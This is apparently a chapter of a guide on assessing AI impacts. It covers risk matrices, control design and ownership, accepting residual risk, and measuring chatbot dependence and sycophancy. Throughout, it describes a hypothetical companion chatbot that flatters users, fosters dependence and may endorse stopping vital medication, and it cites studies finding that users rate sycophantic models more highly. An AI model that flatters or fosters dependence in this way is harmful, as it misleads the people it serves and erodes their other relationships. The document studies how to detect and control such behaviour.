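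Users' ratings of a tool may not reveal much about its quality. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) describes a growing set of tools that use language models to suggest possible harms, and *Privy* (2025) reports a test of one for privacy. Practitioners wrote assessments with either a plain template or a version that included a language model. Privacy experts judged the assessments written with the language model to be better on every measure, but the two groups of practitioners rated their versions about equally useful.

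Govers and colleagues tested AI help in group discussions with 54 people across ten workshops. Some groups considered a chatbot companion and others a system for allocating donor kidneys. For the companion, groups with AI help listed 96 risks, which raters judged more plausible and more severe than the 80 listed by groups without it. For the kidney system, the counts were 46 and 42, with little difference in quality. The AI helped more with benefits and mitigations than with risks. The risks people identified themselves were more systemic and longer-term, while those the AI suggested mostly concerned what the model could or couldn't do.

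Each combination of product, method and AI help had only one group, so a single talkative expert could account for part of a difference between groups. The tool used GPT-4.1, which current models far surpass, so the poor result for kidneys may be out of date. The effect on the participants is harder to dismiss. With AI help, people discussing the companion felt less anxious about it and more willing to recommend it to a friend. They may have been right, since they had also found more mitigations, but a company probably doesn't want the assessment tool to reassure its assessors. One participant noticed that the group became "less critical of what the tool said" when time was short.

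Most participants wanted to think of their own ideas first and use the AI when they got stuck. That seems a sensible rule for the chatbot company too, especially since people were better at spotting slow, social effects such as dependence.

### Ranking the statements

A good discussion produces more impact statements than a company can act on at once. To rank them, the company needs to know how badly each impact would hurt each person affected, how many people it would reach, how likely it is, and whether anyone could undo it.

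Many organisations use a risk matrix, in which staff score severity and likelihood from 1 to 5 and multiply the two. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) describes this method for AI. The table applies it to three illustrative impacts on the chatbot's two million users. Likelihood is the chance that a given user experiences the impact in a year. A score of 1 means less than 1 in 100,000, each step up is ten times more likely, and 5 means more than 1 in 100.

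| Impact | People per year | Severity | Likelihood | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant praise annoys the user | 400,000 (1 in 5) | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Flattering advice costs the user $200 | 20,000 (1 in 100) | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| The chatbot agrees that a user should stop vital medication, and the user dies or suffers permanent damage | 10 (1 in 200,000) | 5 | 1 | 5 |

Ten deaths or permanent injuries a year get the same score as irritating praise, and rank below the loss of $200. These scores are ordinal, so they put things in order but don't measure the distance between them. A severity of 5 is worse than a severity of 1, but not necessarily five times worse. Krisper (2021) explains in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* that multiplication has no defined meaning for such numbers. The company could just as well label its severity levels 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16. Without any change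 to the chatbot, the medication case would then score 16 and come first.

Krisper gives an example with oil leaks. A car that leaks half a litre a week scores 6, and a plane that leaks 100 litres every six months scores 4. The plane leaks 200 litres a year and the car only 26. (Krisper puts the car's total at about 100, which understates the problem.)

Likelihood is also ambiguous, because it can refer to one user or to all users. A given user is very unlikely to die after following the chatbot's medication advice, but with ten expected cases a year, somebody will almost certainly die or suffer permanent damage. If staff score the chance of at least one case, likelihood rises from 1 to 5 and the product from 5 to 25. But this method ignores how many people are harmed, so one case and a million cases get the same score.

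Adding more factors to a score can make the ranking worse. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a company that scores hazards from 1 to 64 by multiplying likelihood, severity and "observability". A hazard that develops gradually scores lower than a sudden one, so dependence on a chatbot would lose points for developing slowly, even though that is part of what makes it hard to notice. The reviewers gave the company no credit for a precisely defined method because they couldn't tell how it arrived at the component scores.

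*Risk assessment at AGI companies* (2023) strongly recommends risk matrices because they are easy to use and allow comparison between different kinds of risk, but it warns that ordinal scales can mislead. It also notes that the more finely staff describe a risk, the more entries they get, each with a lower rating. A team using the six-field template could lower flattery's rank just by splitting it into ten careful statements, so it should rank related statements as a group first.

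Krisper would replace matrices with ranges estimated in real units, which is often possible even with poor data. If the company thinks the medication case affects between 1 in 2 million and 1 in 20,000 users a year, it expects 1 to 100 victims, and even the lower figure deserves attention. But for an effect like lost friendships, the range may be too wide to help.

A simpler safeguard is a severity override, which puts any impact that could kill someone, or permanently damage their health, liberty or livelihood, in the top group regardless of its likelihood. Staff then rank the rest by estimated harm and number of people affected. Human rights assessors similarly address impacts according to a severity scale, as Skoric and colleagues note. Under the UN Guiding Principles, companies that can't deal with everything at once should start with the most severe impacts and those that delay would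 make irreversible.

The override needs a limit, because people can imagine a path from almost any product to a death. The company could require evidence for each step in that path, such as a test result or a similar incident elsewhere. It also must not spend everything on the top group, because the $200 losses still add up to $4 million a year.

### When the recorded impact drifts from the harm

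Even a well-ranked list may contain the wrong things. Metcalf and colleagues distinguish between harm, which people experience, and "impact", the version of harm that institutions agree to record and act on. In an environmental assessment, the impact may be the level of a pollutant in a river, while the harm is that children get ill or a family can no longer eat the fish it catches. Companies, regulators and experts negotiate which impacts count, and the people who suffer most usually have the least say. The researchers accept that impacts are real, but they point out that an impact is a proxy for harm and that people can forget this once the proxy is on a form.

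One of their examples is a tool that helps child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports of abuse to investigate. It predicts whether someone will report the child again and whether the authorities will place the child in foster care. Drawing on work by the political scientist Virginia Eubanks, they argue that both outcomes record what neighbours and officials do, not what happens to children. If officials have treated some families unfairly, the tool learns to predict the same unfair treatment.

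Another example is the human rights assessment that Facebook commissioned on its role in Myanmar. The report listed effects on rights such as security and privacy, including the possibility that Facebook would fail to remove accounts that incited violence. According to Metcalf and colleagues, it did not mention the refugee crisis, in which 650,000 Rohingya fled to Bangladesh. They acknowledge that Facebook removed accounts linked to the Myanmar military, partly because of the assessment. So an abstract report can still lead to action, though here Facebook acted after the harm and under public pressure.

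Checking whether an assessment is complete is also circular, a problem they call the "assessor's regress". A company has to ask whether it found all the harms, but the assessment is how it looks for them. They propose relying on agreement among technical experts, affected communities and others, and on an outside body that can demand changes. Agreement alone doesn't prove that a list is complete, since everyone may have missed the same harm. The outside body matters more because it can reject a list that suits the company. *A relationship and not a thing* (2022) describes proposals to give this role to a government agency, which would require public consultation and publish parts of the assessment. A company can't create that authority for itself, but it can let someone outside the product team reject an impact statement.

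The chatbot company can also store an affected person's own description beside each impact statement, such as "I stopped telling my sister things." This reminds staff of the harm when the register entry has become a percentage. After release, staff can count the complaints that match no statement. A run of them would show that the list is incomplete, even if the assessment missed the gap. Having few would be much weaker evidence that the list is complete, because people who have come to depend on a chatbot may not see anything to complain about.

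## Choosing a control and giving it an owner

The impact statement about dependence describes a path from the chatbot's replies to lapsed friendships and unnoticed bad advice. The company could break this path by changing what the chatbot does, keeping it away from the users most at risk, helping users notice what is happening, or helping them afterwards. To find a control, staff can follow the path and ask at each step what the company could change, and what would happen next if the change failed.

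A company will usually need more than one control, because if it relies on prevention alone, it won't learn when prevention has failed. *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI* (Emett, 2026) recommends designing preventive, detective and corrective controls for significant risks. The guidance was commissioned by COSO, a US private-sector body whose internal control framework many companies use. If the risk is that users become dependent on an AI, a reply that suggests ringing a friend is preventive, a survey of heavy users is detective, and help with finding a counsellor is corrective.

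### The options

| Option | What it costs | When it suits | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not build the system or feature | The income, and any benefit to users | The harm is severe and nothing else reduces it enough | Users turn to a worse product |
| Restrict who uses it, or for what | Lost customers, and checks on age or identity | A few uses or groups carry most of the danger | People lie about their age or reword a banned question |
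| Change the design or training | Engineers' time, retraining and retesting | The system's own behaviour starts the harm | The change has side effects, or a later update undoes it |
| Add a launch gate | Testers' time and delayed releases | Staff can reproduce the behaviour before release | The tests don't resemble real use, or managers overrule them |
| Add human review | Wages for every case, and slower service | There are few decisions and each one matters a lot | Reviewers approve whatever the system suggests |
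| Inform users | Very little | Users understand the warning and have an alternative | Nobody reads it, or users can't act on it |
| Offer appeal and repair | Case handlers and compensation | The company can find the person harmed and put things right | People don't know the system harmed them, or the harm is permanent |

The first option has become very expensive by the time of a launch review, so it should be considered much earlier. NIST calls for an explicit decision on whether to go ahead with development or deployment, and for considering workable alternatives that don't use AI. Emett suggests asking whether generative AI is the right tool before assessing its risks, since software that follows fixed rules is sometimes more reliable. For example, the water company could let callers arrange a payment plan with their phone's keypad. The chatbot company won't cancel its product over dependence,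 but it could leave out notifications that invite users back.

Emett recommends human review in proportion to the risk, but at the chatbot's scale it can't protect individual users. If users send 10 million messages a day and a reviewer needs a minute for each, reading them all would take about 21,000 people working eight-hour days. A team of 21 could read one message in a thousand. That would give the company a good estimate of how often the chatbot gives bad advice, but 999 of every 1,000 bad replies would go unread.

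Review can also come at the wrong point on the path. In the CV-screening example, the recruiter reads only the top 50 CVs, so even a careful recruiter never sees the parent whom the tool ranked 51st.

Informing users is a popular control because it is cheap. ISO recommends checking that users have access to the information and that it is complete, current and accurate. A notice can pass all these checks without changing what anyone does. For example, someone who has stopped ringing friends probably won't start again because of a notice at the bottom of the screen.

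An appeal works well for the job applicant because a person can reread the CV. Dependence involves no decision for a user to appeal, but the company still needs a way for people to report problems.

The company chooses a design change backed by a launch gate. When a user starts a third conversation in a week about a health or relationship worry, the chatbot suggests somebody else to talk to, such as a friend the user has mentioned, a doctor or a helpline. The app stores only a count of these conversations, because a log of people's worries would create a privacy problem. Before each new version goes out, staff test whether it still makes the suggestion.

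The company rejects a daily time limit, which might reduce dependence more but could cut off a housebound user on a bad night. It chooses the suggestion without evidence that it helps users keep their friendships, and some users may feel that the chatbot is dismissing them. The company will have to check separately whether the suggestion appears and whether it helps.

### Wording a control so that someone can check it

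Someone can check a control if its wording specifies who does it, what they do, when they do it, what evidence they keep, and what happens if the result is bad. "Review fairness regularly" is too vague, because a team that glances at one chart a year can claim to have done it, and so can a team that runs tests every week. ISO's management standard requires similar details when an organisation plans how to meet its AI objectives, including who will be responsible, when they will finish and how they will evaluate the results. What happens after a bad result is the easiest part to leave out, because including it commits somebody in advance to an unpopular decision.

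Large AI companies also make vague commitments. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* examined the published safety policies of twelve companies and found that most used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development. The reviewers accept that some flexibility may be practical when the technology is so uncertain. But the vague wording leaves outsiders unable to tell whether a company has kept its commitments.

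The table rewrites two weak controls for the other hypothetical systems.

| Weak wording | Checkable control |
|---|---|
| CV-screening tool: "Review fairness regularly" | On the first Monday of each month, the recruitment analyst runs 500 pairs of CVs through the live tool and files the ranks. The CVs in each pair differ only in a two-year career gap. If those with a gap rank lower by more than the agreed limit, the head of recruitment turns the ranking off that day. Recruiters then read every CV until the tool passes a new test. |
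| Phone bot: "Callers can speak to a person where appropriate" | After failing twice to understand a caller, the bot transfers the call to a member of staff. Every Monday the call-centre manager searches the previous week's log for calls in which the bot failed twice and offered no transfer, and files the list. If there are any, staff take all calls about payments until the supplier has fixed the fault. |

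A stranger with access to the files could find out whether either control ran last month. But a control this specific covers less. The paired CVs would not reveal bias against foreign degrees, which someone doing a general review of fairness might have noticed. The company can keep the general review to find new concerns, as long as it doesn't count the review as a control.

People can also weaken a control without breaking it. The chatbot team could make the test easier to pass by changing "a third conversation in a week" to "a tenth". Emett describes an accounting tool that posts a transaction automatically only when its confidence exceeds a tested level. Changing that level requires approval from more than one person, a record of the evidence, and sample checks afterwards. The chatbot company could require the same steps for any change to its control's wording.

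### Control catalogues

A team can take some of its controls from ISO/IEC 42001, which has an annex of 38 controls in nine groups, covering matters such as data quality, suppliers and information for users. The organisation first works out which controls its risks require, then compares them with the annex to see whether it has missed any. It can also add controls of its own. In a "statement of applicability", it lists the necessary controls and justifies what it has included and excluded.

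Of the 38 controls, 25 require the organisation to document something. The control on societal impacts only requires the organisation to assess and document those impacts throughout the system's life. The main text of the standard also requires the organisation to verify that its treatment of a risk works, and to revise any treatment that doesn't. An auditor could therefore fault the chatbot company for ignoring a control that had failed, but the annex gives the company little guidance on what to do about lonely users.

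In *The Unified Control Framework*, Eisenberg, Gamboa and Sherman (2025) link controls to both risks and laws. The three work at Credo AI, which develops AI governance software. Their framework has 50 risk scenarios, 42 controls, and a library of "policy requirements", which restate legal duties in simpler language. One control can address several risks and several laws. On average, a control covers about four risk scenarios, and adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a system misbehave, covers eight.

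Eisenberg and colleagues, for example, link New York City's Local Law 144 to a general control on fairness testing. The law requires a particular calculation of disparate impact, which compares a system's results across groups, and this calculation becomes a task within that control. A company that already tests for fairness can therefore add one calculation instead of building a second process.

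To build the catalogue, they wrote more than 100 controls, with at least one for every risk, and merged those that overlapped. They then looked for a control to match each duty in Colorado's 2024 AI Act. Only the duty to disclose discrimination that a deployer discovers in its system had no match, so they added a general control for responding to incidents.

For the chatbot, the catalogue includes a scenario called "emotional entanglement" and a control that combines tracking emotional dependency, limiting interaction and safeguarding wellbeing. None of the 50 scenarios mentions flattery, though those on over-reliance and misleading information cover similar problems. If the company had started from the catalogue, it might have missed half of its reviewer's remark.

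Eisenberg and colleagues acknowledge several limits to their work. They assume that each control helps reduce the risks linked to it, but they don't measure by how much. They wrote the controls in general terms, so a company still has to decide who will track emotional dependency, how, and what to do about the results. Claude and GPT-4o drafted the guidance on carrying out each control, and a panel of seven reviewed it. Most of the validation so far has come from interviews with colleagues.

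Most tools in this field have no better evidence behind them. *The "Who", "What", and "How" of Responsible AI Governance* (Kuehnert, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 226 tools and found that only 36.3 per cent mentioned any check of whether the tool was usable or effective, even when hypothetical case studies were counted as checks. It warns that untested tools can create a false sense of assurance. A catalogue seems most useful for checking for omissions after the team has worked out its own controls, which is how ISO's procedure uses it.

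### Who owns the control

A committee makes a poor owner. It acts only when it meets, so a bad test result on the 3rd may wait until the 20th. Each member can assume that another is dealing with the problem, and if nobody does, no individual is at fault. Committees are better at comparing risks across products and asking owners difficult questions. Emett divides the work this way, with a named owner who has the authority to make changes and answers for the outcome, and a committee of legal, compliance, IT and risk staff that receives regular reports and can order corrective action.

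The rule is easy to break. Emett's own sample record, for a tool that reads invoices, lists a department, "AP Ops", as the owner.

The owner of the dependence control must be able to change the chatbot's instructions, remove a feature and hold a release without asking permission. The owner also needs a budget for testing. If each release needs 300 test conversations and a tester spends 12 minutes on each, testing takes 60 hours per release. At $50 an hour and 12 releases a year, that costs $36,000 a year. An owner without that budget will have to ask for it in the week of a launch, when everyone wants to release.

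The EU has a voluntary code for companies whose general-purpose models pose systemic risks. Its safety chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), adds access to information and computing power to the list of resources. Under the code, the executives who run the activities that create a risk, such as the head of research or the head of product, own that risk. Another executive, who must not be responsible for those activities, supports and monitors their work. A board committee or independent body oversees the work, and someone such as the head of internal audit reports to that body on whether the arrangements are adequate.

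It makes more sense for the head of product to own the dependence control than an ethics lead, because the head of product has the power to change the chatbot right away. An ethics lead would have to persuade the head of product to do it. However, an ethics lead would have better incentives, since the head of product wants people to use the chatbot more, so someone other than the head of product should check the work.

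Risk managers call a similar arrangement "three lines of defence". *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) applies it to an AI developer, with the head of research reporting to the chief executive, the chief risk officer to the board or its risk committee, and internal audit to the board or its audit committee. The chief risk officer and internal audit can then report problems to the board without going through the person who would be embarrassed by them.

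The same separation helps within a single control. Emett recommends that people who can configure an AI system should not also approve its outputs. At the chatbot company, the engineer who writes the instruction about suggesting other people shouldn't choose the test conversations or grade them. A company with 15 staff can't afford an audit department, but a colleague from another team can regrade 30 of the 300 conversations.

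Many of the largest developers don't describe such arrangements in public. In the review of twelve safety policies, the median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was zero, and only Anthropic described a similar role in detail. Seven of the twelve scored zero for involving internal audit. The scores date from December 2025 and cover only what companies commit to in writing, so a company may do more in practice.

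AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, make ownership harder to settle. In ordinary software, the team that builds a feature owns its faults. *Risk Architecture for AI-Native Engineering Teams* (2026) points out that an agent's harmful action may involve the model, the person who wrote its instructions, the owner of a tool it used and the manager who approved it. Companies often use a RACI chart, which lists who is responsible, accountable, consulted and informed, but no standard version resolves such a case. After an incident, everyone involved has a reason to blame someone else. *Never compromise with vulnerabilities* (2025) recommends deciding before deployment who owns each task, including incident response and redress for users.

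### When people disagree

Even with clear roles, the owner and the checker will sometimes disagree. The checklist in *Developing Competency in AI Ethics* (2026) includes a procedure for escalating unclear or disputed responsibilities. Organisations whose business units run their own AI projects often lack a single escalation route. According to *An Adaptive Responsible AI Governance Framework for Decentralized Organizations* (2025), a unit may handle an incident itself without the rest of the organisation learning from it.

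Suppose the new chatbot version fails its test, and the head of product says the test conversations are unrealistic. The company could follow this procedure:

1. The release stays on hold while the two sides disagree.
2. Each side writes one page, and the chief executive decides within two working days and records the reason.
3. If the chief executive overrules the checker, the board hears about it at its next meeting.

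The hold matters most because, if a release could go ahead during a dispute, the head of product could win by waiting. The hold also lets the checker delay a release, so the chief executive has a deadline.

Other staff also need a way to raise concerns, including about the owner. ISO recommends a reporting channel that offers confidentiality or anonymity, protects people from reprisals, and has qualified staff with the power to investigate and resolve reports.

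### When the path crosses two organisations

If a bank puts the chatbot into its app, no single organisation controls every step from the chatbot's reply to its effect on a customer. The chatbot company can change the replies but can't see what happens to the bank's customers, such as a missed mortgage payment. The bank has that information but can't retrain the model. ISO requires organisations to allocate responsibilities among suppliers, customers and other parties, and recommends documenting everyone involved and their roles.

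ISO also gives the example of a provider that treats a risk by telling its customer about it, so that the customer can deal with it. This works only if the customer is able to do so. If the provider warns the bank that the chatbot knows little about mortgages, the bank can block questions about them. A warning that the chatbot encourages dependence is much less useful if the bank can't control the replies.

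Each organisation therefore needs its own register entry, with an owner on its own staff, and the contract has to connect the two entries. It might require the chatbot company to send test results 14 days before a new version and let the bank stay on the old one. The bank might have to forward complaints within two working days. Emett notes that vendor changes may call for a duty to notify customers, or for independent verification. In one of the guidance's cases, a vendor's update made a legal team's contract-reading tool less accurate, and the team went back to the earlier version within 24 hours. But a quarterly check had found the problem, so the tool could have been giving worse results for up to three months.

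ISO recommends that a customer require its supplier to correct a system whose effects don't fit the customer's approach to responsible AI. A small customer may have little influence over a large provider, and may have to restrict its use of the system or stop using it.

Before signing, the two companies can test the arrangement by imagining one harmful reply from the model. Each writes down who would receive the complaint, who would correct the model, who would contact the customer and who would pay. If each has named the other for the same task, they have found a task that neither company owns before anyone gets hurt.

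### The register entry

This is the chatbot company's entry for dependence. The dates and amounts are illustrative.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Number and date | 7, opened on 3 February |
| Impact statement | The chatbot answers every personal question itself and never suggests asking anyone else. Users who live alone and consult it daily may stop confiding in friends within three to twelve months, and nobody notices bad advice. |
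| An affected person's words | "I stopped telling my sister things." |
| Priority | Outside the top severity group, and second among the remaining impacts |
| Point of intervention | Before the user stops asking other people |
| Control | On a user's third conversation in a week about a health or relationship worry, the chatbot suggests someone else to talk to. Before each release, staff test this in 300 simulated conversations. |
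| Owner | The head of product, by name, with a named deputy for absences |
| Powers and budget | Can change instructions, remove features and hold a release; $36,000 a year for tests |
| Who runs the test | The test lead, who does not write the chatbot's instructions |
| Who checks it | The head of risk, who has 30 conversations regraded for each release |
| Evidence | Conversations, grades, version number and the owner's decision, kept for three years |
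| Metric and baseline | Open. The research lead proposes them by 17 February. |
| Threshold | Open. The owner and the head of risk agree on it by 24 February. |
| Response to a failed test | The owner holds the release, the team changes the chatbot, and staff repeat the test |
| Escalation | To the chief executive, who decides within two working days |
| Other organisations | The bank, whose head of digital services owns the matching entry |
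| Remaining impact | Accepted until 31 August |
| Status and next review | Control designed but not yet running. Review by 31 August, or before any change to what the chatbot remembers. |

Two fields are still open, but each has a person assigned to it and a due date. Until the company fills them in, no version can fail the test. The release planned for 1 March therefore has to wait, which gives the head of product a reason to help.

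### Accepting what remains

Controls rarely remove an impact entirely. Suppose the company guesses that 40,000 of its two million users will consult the chatbot daily about personal worries. It also guesses that, without a control, one in 20 of them, or 2,000 people, would drift away from their friends within a year. If the suggestion helps half of those people, the other 1,000 would still drift away. The company can do more, change its plans, or openly accept that number.

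ISO requires designated managers to approve the acceptance of remaining AI risks. NIST calls for documenting the remaining risks to organisations that acquire the system and to its end users. The company's acceptance record could read as follows:

- **What remains:** about 1,000 people a year who lose touch with friends. This is a guess, and the true number could be several times higher or lower.
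- **Why the company accepts it:** a daily limit might help some of these people but would cut off others who have nobody else to ask at night.
- **Who signs:** the chief executive, with the head of risk's opinion attached. The head of product does not sign, because heavy use helps that person meet sales targets.
- **Until when:** 31 August, six months after release.
- **What would reopen it sooner:** a change to the chatbot's memory, or evidence that the suggestion makes no difference.
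- **Who hears about it:** the bank, and users through the help pages.

The end date also needs a consequence. If nobody signs again by 31 August, the acceptance lapses and the daily limit takes effect. Without one, people will probably forget the date, and a temporary decision will become permanent by default.

The record should also include any objections from the affected people who attended the company's workshop, so that the next person to sign will see them.

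The company should be much more reluctant to accept a remaining impact in the top severity group. If its controls cut the expected victims in the medication case from ten a year to two, the chief executive shouldn't approve this alone, and lost sales would be a poor reason for accepting the remaining two. The board would need to know what those users would probably have done without the chatbot, and why the company doesn't block the chatbot from discussing whether to stop taking a prescribed drug.

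## Choosing a metric that stands for the impact

The research lead at the chatbot company has until 17 February to propose a metric for dependence. The company can't see whether users stop confiding in friends, so it needs a proxy and reasons to think the proxy will rise and fall with the harm.

Social scientists have long had the same difficulty with ideas such as intelligence and ideology. In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) apply social science methods to computer systems. They use the word "construct" for something that researchers can't observe directly and have to infer from things they can. One of their examples is socioeconomic status. Income is an easy proxy for it, but would rank a wealthy artist with a low income too low. Anyone who uses income is assuming that such cases don't matter much, and Jacobs and Wallach want people to state and test assumptions like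 this before using the numbers.

### From an idea to a number

Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that evaluating generative AI is a measurement problem of this kind. In their approach, evaluators first narrow everything a word might mean to an explicit definition, which includes what to observe and how to combine the observations. They then create a measurement rule, such as a classifier or instructions for graders, and apply it to data. They test both the definition and the rule before anyone relies on the results. Wallach and colleagues say that AI researchers often go straight from a loose idea to a finished test, which makes it hard to know what the test measures.

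The chatbot company could work through the steps like this:

| Step | Flattery in relationship advice | Dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Define the concept | The chatbot supports the user's view more firmly than the evidence allows | The user stops confiding in other people |
| Choose what to observe | Replies that blame an absent person on the user's word alone, or praise a plan and ignore an obvious flaw | The number of people with whom the user discussed a personal worry in the past month |
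| Write the rule | A conversation counts if it contains at least one such reply | Ask at sign-up and again six months later. A user counts if the number has fallen by half or more |
| Test it | Counsellors grade the same conversations without seeing the first grades | Ask a friend or relative of some volunteers the same question |

Separating the definition from the rule lets more people take part. A counsellor can judge whether a housebound woman who talks to the chatbot every night, and still rings her sister, is dependent on it, even if the counsellor would probably have little to say about the wording of a classifier's instructions.

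The definition of dependence needs that debate because psychologists haven't settled the concept. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) reports on a review of 12 studies of people's bonds with robots and chatbots. The reviewers found that these bonds can matter a great deal to people, but that the studies don't show true attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction. Calling a metric "addiction rate" would therefore overstate the evidence. The company's narrower definition, losing people to confide in, doesn't depend on how psychologists settle the concept.

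Sycophancy has the opposite problem, because many measures already exist but they measure different things. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) identifies five main ways of testing for it. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) uses three benchmarks. The first tests whether a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects. The second tests whether it sides with the opinions of a user who has just described their beliefs, and the third tests for social sycophancy, which means protecting the user's self-image too much. A chatbot could do well on the first by sticking to correct arithmetic and still do badly on the third by telling every user that their ex was to blame for the breakup.

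Each approach can also misclassify other behaviour as flattery. *BASIL* (2025) notes that a user's objection may contain real evidence, in which case it is reasonable for the model to change its answer. Other tests compare a model's replies with people's replies to the same request for advice. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) warns that a gap between these replies may reflect broader differences between models and people, such as in moral judgement.

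### Reliability and validity

A measurement is reliable if repeating it gives about the same result when nothing has changed. It is valid if it measures what people think it measures. Jacobs and Wallach illustrate poor reliability with Tim Clifford, a New York teacher with 26 years' experience. A statistical model that rated teachers by their students' test results gave him 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next, though his teaching is very unlikely to have changed that much.

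Their best example of poor validity comes from US healthcare. Hospitals and insurers used software to find the patients who most needed extra care, and it predicted each patient's future costs as a proxy for need. But cost also depends on access to care, and less had been spent on Black patients than on white patients with comparable needs. In one system that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, only 18 per cent of the patients the software selected were Black. The software could have scored patients consistently and still chosen the wrong people.

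A metric can be reliable without being valid, and high reliability scores make the two easy to confuse. In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026), four language models rated replies on six items, and Cronbach's alpha, a measure of reliability, was above 0.99. Alpha approaches 1 when the items rise and fall together, which could also happen if all six measured politeness instead of sycophancy. The ratings also rose steadily across five sets of replies, each designed to be more sycophantic than the last, which is better evidence of validity.

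A valid measure should also not pick up things it isn't supposed to measure, a property social scientists call discriminant validity. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues, 2026) presents an eight-item questionnaire, developed with 877 participants, whose three components are uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement. On average, participants rated chatbots instructed to flatter 4.09 out of 5 and chatbots instructed to challenge the user 2.70. In a repeat with new participants, the averages were 3.94 and 2.92.

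But chatbots that people found more sycophantic also tended to seem more empathetic, with correlations of 0.32 and 0.24 in the two studies. Dropping the excitement items wouldn't help much, because uncritical agreement had a correlation of 0.34 with empathy in both studies. Either the scale partly measures warmth, or warm chatbots really do flatter more. Rehani and colleagues lean towards the second explanation. Either way, a company that lowers this score may make its chatbot colder, so it should track warmth separately.

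The wording of a test can create its result. Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026) audited SycEval, a benchmark in which users object to a model's answers, in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*. SycEval's developers had reported that models give way more often when the objection comes before the model answers. However, the milder early objections named a specific answer, while the milder late ones only asked whether the model was sure. Naming an answer alone raised the rate at which models followed the user by 14 to 50 percentage points. When both early and late objections named an answer, the effect of timing reversed in three of the five comparisons.

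Gupta and colleagues tested small open models, so the size of the effect may not carry over to a commercial chatbot, but the check they recommend still applies and takes little work. Testers at the chatbot company can reword 50 of their 400 conversations, changing "I'm thinking of quitting" to "I've decided to quit", and run both versions. If the failure rate jumps, the metric depends heavily on the testers' wording.

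### Exposure, operation and outcome

Metrics for an impact come in three kinds. An exposure metric counts how many people are in a position to experience the harm. An operation metric shows whether a control is running as planned, and an outcome metric shows what happened to people. This is what the research lead proposes for dependence, with illustrative figures:

| Kind | What staff count | Out of | Baseline | First result |
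|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | Users with three or more conversations about a health or relationship worry in a week | All users active that week | 5 per cent in a trial with volunteers | First week after release |
| Operation | Test conversations in which the chatbot suggests someone else to talk to | 300 test conversations | 6 of 300, before the design change | Before release |
| Outcome | Heavy users who confide in half as many people as at sign-up, or fewer | Heavy users who answer both surveys | The same share among similar people without the chatbot | Mid-August |

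The operation metric is the easiest to collect and the most tempting to report alone, but it doesn't show whether users act on the suggestion. If the suggestion appears in all 300 test conversations, users may be calling their friends or closing the message unread. Counts of training sessions and completed reviews are even less directly related to the harm. A company could train every employee and review every release while the number of isolated users doubled, and a register containing only these counts would show no problem.

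Still, the outcome is hard to interpret without them. If heavy users are losing touch with friends and the suggestion appears in 300 of 300 tests, the company probably chose the wrong control. If it appears in 40 of 300, the company hasn't really tried the control yet. The company also needs the exposure figure to estimate how many people are affected. Its guess of 2,000 isolated people assumed 40,000 heavy users, and with 400,000 the estimate would be 20,000.

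Even with a comparison group, the survey can't fully separate the chatbot's effect from the users' own habits. In a study of emotional use of ChatGPT, researchers at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI found that both the model's behaviour and the user's can influence social and emotional outcomes.

The company also learns the outcome late. By August, the people it hoped to protect may already have lost friends, so the company needs an early signal, such as the share of volunteers in long-running trials who mention talking to someone else about the same worry. An early signal is a guess about cause and effect, which the August survey can test. If people who mentioned nobody in March kept as many friends as the rest, the company should stop using the signal.

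User satisfaction is a particularly bad early signal here. The experiments in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) measured how willing people were to repair a conflict after discussing it with an AI model, which is much closer to the harm. Those who had talked to a sycophantic model were less willing. They also rated its answers more highly, trusted it more and were more likely to want to use it again, so a company tracking satisfaction would have concluded that the sycophantic model was better.

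### Correcting a classifier's count

The test before release shows how the chatbot handles plans that staff invented. To find out how often it flatters real people, the company takes 2,000 relationship-advice conversations from its trial, with the volunteers' permission. A classifier, here a language model with grading instructions, flags 235 of them (11.75 per cent) as sycophantic.

The classifier makes mistakes, and the company needs to know how many. Graders check it on 300 conversations from earlier tests, of which they judge 100 sycophantic and 200 acceptable. The classifier flags 80 of the 100, so its sensitivity, the share of real cases it catches, is 0.80. It passes 190 of the 200, so its specificity, the share of acceptable conversations it correctly leaves alone, is 0.95. The company can then estimate the true rate:

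true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

= (0.1175 + 0.95 − 1) ÷ (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.0675 ÷ 0.75 = 0.09, or 9 per cent

The top line removes the false alarms. The classifier would flag 5 per cent of conversations even if the chatbot never flattered anyone, and subtracting that from 11.75 leaves 6.75. The bottom line allows for the sycophantic conversations the classifier misses. It flags 80 per cent of sycophantic conversations and 5 per cent of acceptable ones, so the flagged rate rises by only 0.75 percentage points for each point of real sycophancy. Working forwards confirms the answer. If 180 of the 2,000 conversations are sycophantic, the classifier correctly flags 144 of them and wrongly flags 91 of the other 1,820, for a total of 235 flags.

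Epidemiologists know this formula as the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper on estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) recommend it for language models that grade other models in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. They show that raw rates are too high when the true rate is low, and too low when it is high. For this classifier, false positives and false negatives cancel out at a true rate of 20 per cent, so the correction changes little near that rate. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026), a study of security flaws in add-ons for AI agents, used a classifier with similar error rates, and the correction moved its estimate only from 26.1 to 26.5 per cent.

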